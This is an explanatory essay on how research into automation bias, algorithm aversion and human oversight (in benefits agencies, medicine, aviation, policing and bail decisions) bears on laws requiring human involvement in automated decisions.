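# Using research on how people respond to algorithms to regulate automated decisions

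## Why a rule on human involvement depends on how people behave

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or release before trial. An automated decision is a decision about a person that an algorithm makes, or that a human makes after seeing an algorithm's output. Many laws restrict solely automated decisions, which have no human involvement that counts under the law, but allow much the same decisions when a person takes part. The usual reason is that the person will notice when the algorithm is wrong. Whether people do notice is a factual question that researchers in psychology and engineering studied for decades before legislators took it up.

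Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency sees a fraud score in each claimant's file and decides whether to stop the payment. The software has flagged 100 claimants, and 30 of the flags are wrong. If she confirms every flag, 30 people lose money the agency owes them, the same result as if the software had decided alone. If she overrides 30 flags (an override is a final decision that departs from the advice) but cannot tell good flags from bad ones, then on average she clears 9 wrongly flagged people and 21 correctly flagged ones. That leaves 21 wrong stops and 21 missed frauds, so the errors rise from 30 to 42. She reduces the errors only if more than half of her overrides fall on wrong flags. A law may weigh a wrongly stopped benefit more heavily than a missed fraud, which moves the break-even point, but the result still depends on the score and how she uses it. A rule that requires only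 a human decision is met in all of these cases.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a computer program to identify benefit fraud. In some cases the program made the finding alone. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and found 93% of them wrong, according to a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Staff had some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. According to the agency's interim notice, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had reviewed 14,454 of these so far that year and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

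The gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure the staff's contribution. Nothing suggests that cases were assigned to staff at random, and the second review was only half finished. In addition, 72% of the reversals in the staff group came from a single agency practice, averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone who worked in January and claimed in March appear to have earned wages in March. A staff member who checked the computer's finding by the same method would have confirmed it. Another 15% of the reversals followed from information that the agency obtained only by contacting the claimant again, so a reversal does not always mean that someone misread the file. The notice does show that people took part in these decisions and that nearly half of the reviewed findings were reversed.

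### Three places for the human

A rule can put the reviewer, the person who answers for the decision, at different points.

The reviewer may decide with advice, meaning any score, ranking, classification or recommendation that an algorithm shows to the person deciding. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff who take calls about neglect or abuse see this prediction, along with other information, before choosing which families to investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the county stresses that supervisors keep "full discretion".

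A reviewer may instead confirm a decision before it takes effect. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a law review article on automation in American government, described benefit systems in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida that worked out a claimant's eligibility and the amount due before an eligibility worker issued the final decision. The worker already has a complete answer on the screen, and accepting it takes the least effort. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

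The remaining possibility is to review decisions afterwards, on request. Citron's example is a federal program that matches databases to find parents who owe child support, and leaves a wrongly matched parent to appeal. The program wrongly linked one man to a $206,000 debt, and he needed a lawyer and more than two months to convince a district attorney's office of the mistake. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review. But a reviewer on appeal has the affected person's own account, which the confirming clerk usually lacks. The 15% of Michigan reversals that rested on new information suggest that this can matter a good deal.

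### Ways of responding to advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the caseworker approves a claim with an obviously forged payslip because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, the caseworker stops the benefit even though genuine payslips in the file show that the flag is mistaken.

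Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, a caseworker might see the score fail once, ignore it from then on, and make more mistakes than the software would have made. People can also show both tendencies. Researchers call it selective adherence when someone follows advice more readily if it fits what they already believe, for instance by accepting fraud flags on foreign-born claimants and questioning flags on everybody else.

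A rule-maker presumably wants appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The caseworker stops the payment when the file supports the flag and keeps it running when the payslips show it is wrong. This is harder to legislate for than either more trust or less. A stern warning against trusting the computer may well lead caseworkers to override more flags, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones, and in the example of the 100 flags the result depended on which flags they overrode.

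### What existing rules assume

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads from academic papers and news reports, and added manuals, policies and court cases on the Allegheny tool and on risk assessment tools in criminal justice. He sorted the documents by their main principle.

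| Approach | Documents | What they are | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All laws or bills | A person's presence changes the result |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 documents on risk assessment tools | People depart from the advice when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance documents | A person with authority and understanding will use them well |

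The sample is not random, and a quarter of it concerns a few disputed American tools. The counts are therefore better evidence of the range of approaches than of how common each one is.

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which legislators from Kenya to Argentina have imitated. Twelve of the laws and bills that restrict such decisions also give people a right to have a human reconsider the decision afterwards. Green sees two gaps in these restrictions. They do not cover the cases that cause the most outcry, because in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice and child welfare a human usually makes the final decision already. Read literally, they also exempt decisions with almost any human involvement, which gives an organisation a reason to hire someone to approve automated decisions without scrutiny.

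By contrast, the discretion documents treat human involvement as a reason to permit the tool. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, wrote that staff should override the computed risk where their professional judgment differs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of the same score in sentencing on the basis that judges would exercise discretion over it. Documents in the "meaningful" group state that human involvement must be able to change the outcome, out of concern that discretion on paper may be a token gesture. None of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identified three elements in them: authority to disagree with the algorithm, some understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information.

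Green's main finding is that these documents appeal to rights and dignity and rarely cite evidence that people can do what the rule expects of them. When they cite research on people and algorithms, it is mostly to warn of over-reliance. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, came to a similar view after a close reading of three EU policy papers on AI. Statutes seldom cite research on anything, and 23 of Green's 41 documents are laws or bills, so the guidance papers are the fairer test. Still, Green notes that governments often defend the algorithms as "evidence-based", and it seems reasonable to hold rules on human involvement to the same standard.

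Green also makes the stronger claim that the vast majority of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, and he uses it to argue for moving the burden of proof onto the agency that wants the tool. His claim about the research is more open to dispute than the survey. He cites an evaluation in which Allegheny staff overrode many of their tool's errors, so oversight can work in at least some conditions.

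### How the research reached the law

Most of the relevant evidence comes from two neighbouring fields. Human factors research studies how people work with machines and how to arrange that work to reduce dangerous mistakes. Human-computer interaction studies how people use computer systems, and includes many of the recent experiments on algorithmic advice. Koulu traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to post-war American work on aviation safety, particularly a list of 11 statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Fitts assigned judgment and improvisation to people, and speed and computation to machines. Much policy writing still describes the division of labour in roughly this way.

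The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

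Automation makes it harder both to take over and to keep watch. An operator who takes over needs skills that fade without use, and needs them when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

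Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the plant's operator. The computer decides faster than the operator and on more variables, so the operator cannot follow it step by step and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, whose own judgment was inadequate, so the operator has no clear standard for accepting or refusing its decisions.

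Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a benefits office. Speed matters less there, because a caseworker with enough time can look up a claimant's payslips, while a plant operator in an emergency has no time for such checks. The problem of fading skill applies fairly well, as does the awkward position of someone who must check a system that management bought because it outperforms her. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. But a later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, drew on case studies in three domains and concluded that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Drafters of oversight rules use the same standard remedies as the human factors discipline (training, procedures, design, more automation), and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human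 factors'* that these can enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

Citron brought this research into legal scholarship. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised them. Citron put much of the blame on automation bias and concluded that lawyers should not make too much of the difference between a fully automated system and one with a human in it. But she also notes in her footnotes that Colorado's workers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and that officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. At least some of the staff had noticed the errors but had no proper way to correct them, so a rule aimed only at inattention would have done little for claimants.

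Automation bias entered legislation by name in the EU's AI Act of 2024, sixteen years after Citron's article. The Act requires providers, the organisations that build high-risk AI systems, to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier norm of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The reference was already in the European Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative record contains little explanation for it. An opinion of the European Parliament referred to experiments, but the final recitals no longer explain the point. The Act mentions no other psychological bias, such as algorithm aversion or selective adherence.

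### Kinds of evidence and their limits

The studies that a regulator might lean on differ in what they can support.

In a laboratory task, volunteers make a series of judgments with known answers, and the researcher controls who sees advice and how often it is wrong. If the researcher assigns volunteers to different versions at random, a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the advice or to the way the screen presents it. Such tasks are therefore good for finding causes and comparing designs, but they are a weak guide to the size of an effect in an office, because the volunteers have no caseload, no manager and often no training in the subject.

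Scenario experiments with professionals solve part of this problem. The EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong, and another in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. These participants have the expertise that an oversight rule depends on, and the researcher still knows the right answer. But mistakes harm nobody, participants know they are being studied, and researchers may plant more errors than a working system would make, because one error in 50 cases would reveal very little. A regulator can learn from such a study that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this will happen in practice.

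A field trial introduces the tool for some staff or some cases in the course of real work and compares the decisions. It comes closest to answering the regulator's question, but it allows less control. An agency can hardly give its staff wrong advice about real claimants on purpose, the right answer may emerge years later or never, and the result applies to one office and one tool. A regulator should also check whether the decisions in a study described as a field experiment took effect on anyone. The EDPS, for example, applies the term "field experiments" to a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to limit bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that design, and others saw none.

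Decision logs record the advice and the final decision, and sometimes the time between them. They cover real cases, often thousands of them, and show how frequently reviewers override the advice and for whom. They seldom show whether the override was right. When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Logs also don't give the reasons for a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers had the power to change the category. According to the EDPS, workloads were excessive, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. If the log from such an office showed few overrides, it would look the same as one from an office where advisers had checked each case and agreed with the algorithm.

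## When people follow wrong advice

An office may also log few overrides because its advisers have stopped looking for the algorithm's mistakes. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people stop checking. It can happen to advisers who are neither lazy nor convinced that the algorithm is infallible.

### How advice takes the place of evidence

Before her agency bought fraud software, a caseworker had to read the payslips and the application form to judge whether a claim was sound. Now the software gives her an answer when she opens each file. She needs the payslips only to check that answer, but reading them takes as long as before, so she reads fewer of them and spends the time on the next file or on the phone. Most of the software's flags are right, and nothing prompts her to go back to the payslips.

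Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on this behaviour and explained it through attention. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, as when a pilot using autopilot stops looking at the instruments. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that a similar shift of attention underlies automation bias. People who trust a system give less attention to the underlying evidence. This does no harm while the advice is right, and each week without a problem makes it easier to neglect the evidence further.

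Wrong advice can get past the caseworker in several ways. She may open only some of the payslips, or none. She may read them, see that they contradict the flag, and decide that the software must have information she doesn't. She may also look at the contradictory figure without taking it in. Experiments with automated aids suggest that all of these happen. A rule that makes her open every document therefore helps only if she would otherwise have left some unopened.

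A reviewer's own account may not reliably show what she checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits, where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signals they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely says she looked at the evidence may be making the same mistake.

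### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose that 2 flags in 100 are wrong and that a full check of a file takes half an hour. Checking all 100 files takes 50 hours and finds two mistakes at most. That would not be worth the time if the flag only determined which leaflet a claimant received, but 25 hours of work for each mistake may be well worth it if the flag stops someone's income.

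Automation bias means checking a tool's advice less than its error rate and the harm of an error would justify, or disregarding good contrary evidence after finding it, so a single wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove it. To show the bias, a researcher needs a comparison, for example with people who do the same task without the advice.

Checking also takes up the caseworker's time, while the claimant suffers from any mistake the caseworker misses. A caseworker with a target to meet can sensibly do far less checking than the people in the files need. A warning about cognitive bias would not change this difference in their interests.

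### What the flight simulator showed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had the aid, which monitored the system, displayed a message for each event and named the right response.

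Across 100 events, the aid displayed nothing for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

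The students did this even though they underestimated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time on each count. But those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap between students with and without the aid as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Each failure therefore reduced correct responses by roughly four times as much as each piece of good advice increased them. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once about one message in five was wrong, although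 people would presumably become more careful before then.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a partner would reduce errors. Students working in pairs, with both responsible for monitoring, made as many errors as students working alone. This result is discouraging for rules that only add a second signature, although the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve and neither student had any stake in the outcome.

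### Doctors and computer diagnoses

Medicine has produced the most evidence on professionals. The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) covered 74 studies and pooled the few with comparable figures. It estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that number to about 25. This is an average, and the effect varies a good deal between tasks and systems.

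Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital later used a design that makes the effect easier to see. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The two rounds were two weeks apart, in random order. Beforehand, the researchers explained how accurate the system was, gave examples of its mistakes and warned the clinicians not to rely on it completely. The table gives the results as shares of all 8,000 pairs of readings.

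| AI's diagnosis | Clinician without AI | Clinician right with AI | Clinician wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 79.9% | 0.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the clinician was right without the AI but wrong with it, and the AI was also wrong. They found 132 of these cases (the 1.7% in the table), which made up 45.5% of the clinicians' 290 mistakes with the AI. The share is high partly because the AI helped clinicians avoid most of their other mistakes. Without it, the same clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes. With it, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the AI's own score of about 91%.

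A regulator may learn more from the 7% of readings in the table where the clinician was right when working alone and the AI was wrong. Clinicians kept their right answer in about three-quarters of these. Even the count of 132 may be too high. In 0.8% of readings, a clinician moved from a wrong answer to the right one while the AI was wrong, and the AI is unlikely to have caused those changes. People who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds, which presumably explains some of the 132 as well.

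The clinicians did not notice the effect. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An agency that asks its staff whether they rely too much on a tool should expect a similar answer.

This was a laboratory test of a single diagnosis, and some of the authors worked for an AI company or held a patent related to the system. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of patients' treatment in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary medication as a result.

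### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can argue for its diagnosis in writing, whereas the knee system gave only a label and a confidence level. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that fluent, confident prose may make advice more convincing than it should be. The reviewers found no study that tested this directly. But recent trials show that doctors follow wrong advice from language models, even when they can choose whether to look at it.

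In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered recommendations without errors, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about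 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

The 14-point gap probably includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from errors, because doctors who received correct advice presumably did better than they would have done alone. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the harm, which is the part due to automation bias, can't be measured separately. But the scores average over all six cases, including three in which everyone had good advice, so the gap on the three flawed cases was probably wider than 14 points.

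A comparison with people's unaided performance is more informative on this point. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports on an American trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of an AI model that read images. When the researchers gave them systematically biased predictions, their accuracy fell by more than 11% from its unaided level. The model was different, but the result makes it less likely that the loss in Pakistan came only from the absence of good advice.

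A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Every doctor received the flawed advice, so the trial cannot show how much harm it did. Half of them also saw signals of how reliable each recommendation was, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9), but it suggests some of the harm is avoidable.

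The researchers planted the errors in both trials, so the arrival of better models since then matters little for these results. Doctors would see fewer mistakes from a better model, which might also affect how prepared they are for one.

### Police officers and facial recognition

Most of these experiments took place without the pressures of a working shift. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed police officers at work for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a list of wanted people. When the software found a possible match, officers were supposed to compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person.

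Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the people they wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one.

The officers rejected 16 matches. If all 16 were wrong, which nobody could confirm because the people walked on, the officers filtered out about half of the false matches. But nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the people on the list. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening. This fits automation bias but does not prove it, because comparing strangers' faces is hard even without a computer's suggestion, and the trial had no group of officers who judged the same pairs of images without one. The number of wrongful stops matters to someone drafting a rule, whichever explanation is correct.

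### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Research fairly consistently supports workload as a cause. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks compete for attention, and Goddard and colleagues listed workload and time pressure among the likely influences. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift as a factor, and reports that the effect seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This last point matters for government screening tools, because an officer who receives only the flagged files will never look at the people the software wrongly passed over.

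The evidence on task difficulty is less clear. Goddard and colleagues listed complex tasks among the conditions that encourage reliance. Yet in Skitka's first experiment, students who found the task easy followed more of the wrong instructions. How hard the advice is to check may matter more than how hard the task is. Students in the simulator could detect a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but those who found the task easy may not have thought even that necessary. In the knee study, the AI misled clinicians most often on scans where its own output was uncertain and the screen displayed a confidence of only 25%. Perhaps those scans were also hard for people, which would have made clinicians more willing to accept a suggestion.

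Experience usually helps people resist wrong advice, but only to a degree. *Augmentation or erosion* gives figures from Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study of 27 radiologists, which the EDPS also cites. The radiologists were told that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

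| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The pattern was similar in the knee study, though the numbers were much smaller. Over 200 scans, the AI misled specialists in sports medicine an average of 1.6 times each and clinicians from outside the field 4.5 times each. But the outsiders also gained the most from the AI, with their accuracy rising from 79.0% to 95.5%. Withholding advice from inexperienced staff would protect them from its errors but lose most of the benefit. In one study of pilots, however, the more experienced ones were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report.

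A sense of responsibility may also matter, though it is hard to create through instructions. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. The pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The better a tool has performed, the less likely people are to catch its next mistake. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors. An agency that improves its software can therefore expect fewer wrong recommendations, but it can also expect staff to be less likely to stop each one.

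### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Reviewers follow wrong advice partly through inattention, but even a reviewer who reads every file and reasons perfectly will miss most rare errors if her evidence is weak.

Suppose a payslip appears to contradict the fraud flag in 80% of wrongly flagged files and, because some people forge their payslips, in 10% of correctly flagged ones. If 30 flags in 100 are wrong, the caseworker will find such a payslip in 24 wrongly flagged files and 7 correctly flagged ones. She would be right to override the flag in 24 of those 31 cases, or 77%. Now suppose the agency buys better software and only 10 flags in 1,000 are wrong. She will find such a payslip in 8 wrongly flagged files and 99 correctly flagged ones, and would be right to override the flag only about 7% of the time.

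The same payslip is a good reason for her to override the poor software, but with the good software it is a reason to telephone the employer. If the agency gives her no time for the call, following the flag is more accurate, but the eight people with genuine payslips lose their benefits. So the better the software is, the more a reviewer needs evidence stronger than what is already in the file.

Because wrong flags are rare, she also gets little practice in recognising them. If she handles 50 flags a week and one in 100 is wrong, she meets a wrong one about every two weeks. She may never find out which it was, unless the claimant appeals. On most days every flag is right, so she comes to think that checking is a waste of time.

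Researchers usually plant errors far more often than a good tool would make them. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12% of events, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten, and half the recommendations in the flawed group in Pakistan contained errors. People who see errors that often have a reason to stay alert. Such studies therefore probably overestimate how many wrong decisions a good tool would cause, but underestimate the chance that any single error gets through.

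### From volunteers to officials

The 1999 experiment used students who took part for course credit, and many newer studies recruit online workers. Officials might follow wrong advice more or less often than these volunteers. An official may check the advice more because she has legal duties and her decision affects a real person, or less because she has a caseload to get through and has used the same tool for months. Volunteers also lose nothing by disagreeing with the computer, whereas an official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong may have to explain herself, while a colleague who followed it can blame the software.

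The studies of pilots and doctors show that trained professionals are also prone to automation bias. But they could check the advice against other evidence. A pilot can read a gauge, and a trained doctor can see a torn ligament on a scan. Many public decisions rest on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or whether a child will come to harm within two years. On the day of the decision, nothing in the file can show that such a prediction is wrong. An official can check whether the data behind the score are correct and whether the score leaves out something important, but she can't check whether the prediction will come true. Studies of tasks with a visible right answer may therefore overstate how easily she could catch wrong advice.

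## When people reject good advice or apply it unequally

An official who can't check a prediction can still refuse to act on it, and American judges often do. In one large city, judges released more than half of the defendants a risk tool recommended detaining, and detained about one in eight of those it recommended releasing. These figures might reassure someone who has read only about automation bias.

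People make mistakes by rejecting advice as well as by following it. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, distinguishes failing to correct wrong advice from wrongly "correcting" right advice. A rule aimed only at over-reliance can do harm if it makes reviewers override more advice at random, and the harm is greater when the tool is accurate. If 5 fraud flags in 100 are wrong and a caseworker overrides 10 of the 100 at random, errors rise from 5 to 14 on average.

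### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Volunteers had to bet on forecasts made either by a statistical model or by a person. Beforehand, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the person, and others saw both or neither. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

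Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their volunteers made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some volunteers that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Volunteers changed their estimates more towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

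The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's volunteers had not seen the algorithm fail, and the researchers compared its advice with advice from strangers. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave its advice less weight than lay people did. The type of task probably matters too. The Parliament Magazine reports that people rely too much or too little on algorithms depending on whether they see the task as objective or subjective. Many officials would regard assessing a parent's fitness to raise a child as subjective, unlike estimating a stranger's weight, which has a correct answer.

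A caseworker in her first week with a fraud score is roughly like Logg's volunteers, who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Once she has seen a family wrongly lose its benefits because of the score, she is closer to Dietvorst's volunteers, who had seen the algorithm err. She also has years of experience and her own opinion of each file, both of which make aversion to the score more likely. An office's response to a tool may therefore change over time even if the software doesn't, so a study of the first few months could be misleading.

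### What judges did with risk scores

Researchers have studied judges' use of risk scores in three American settings, and the judges did not have to follow the advice in any of them. In Kentucky, judges decide whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. From June 2011, the state recommended that they not require money from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the change in release rates with the change that full compliance would have produced, and Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the effect of the recommendation itself.

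In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could be punished outside jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the score was introduced. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a tool recommended release or detention.

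| Setting | Departures from the advice | Custody and offending | Racial gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Release rate rose 4 points, against 37 if judges had followed the advice | Fewer lower-risk defendants had to put up money | Wider after the recommendation |
| Virginia, sentencing | Judges diverted fewer than half of those the tool recommended diverting | No overall change in incarceration and no robust fall in reoffending | No detectable change statewide, but wider in the courts that responded most to the score |
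| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations | Misconduct 2.4 points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release | About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the tool |

The overrides in the city are less lenient than they look, because judges overrode the tool to be stricter slightly more often than to be more lenient. The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, and judges overrode 12% of those recommendations, or about 10% of all cases. Lenient overrides made up just under 9% of all cases.

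To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges roughly at random. Some judges released almost everyone with a given score, and those defendants' behavior shows roughly how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The researchers could then estimate how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the tool had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people isn't necessarily worse at judging risk.

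About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is imprecise (its standard error is 14 points), but a simpler comparison also suggests that the judges, on average, did not detain the riskier defendants. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

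The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and in similar cases, so an agency that only counted overrides could not have told the two groups apart. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better one.

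### Overrides that reflect other goals

All this assumes that the judges were trying to predict misconduct. That is a fair assumption in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent rearrests or weighted offences by their cost to society. Judges who pass sentence have wider aims, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice to put another aim first.

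Virginia's tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges presumably knew that young defendants were more likely to reoffend but also considered them less to blame. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically and suggest that they had other objectives.

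Walter cites a 2022 version of the same study as showing that if judges had followed the advice, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss of public safety. But whether the judges were right also depends on how the legislature wants courts to treat young people, a question that measuring predictive accuracy cannot answer. If the score includes age but the law treats youth as a mitigating factor, the rule should specify what judges do when the two conflict.

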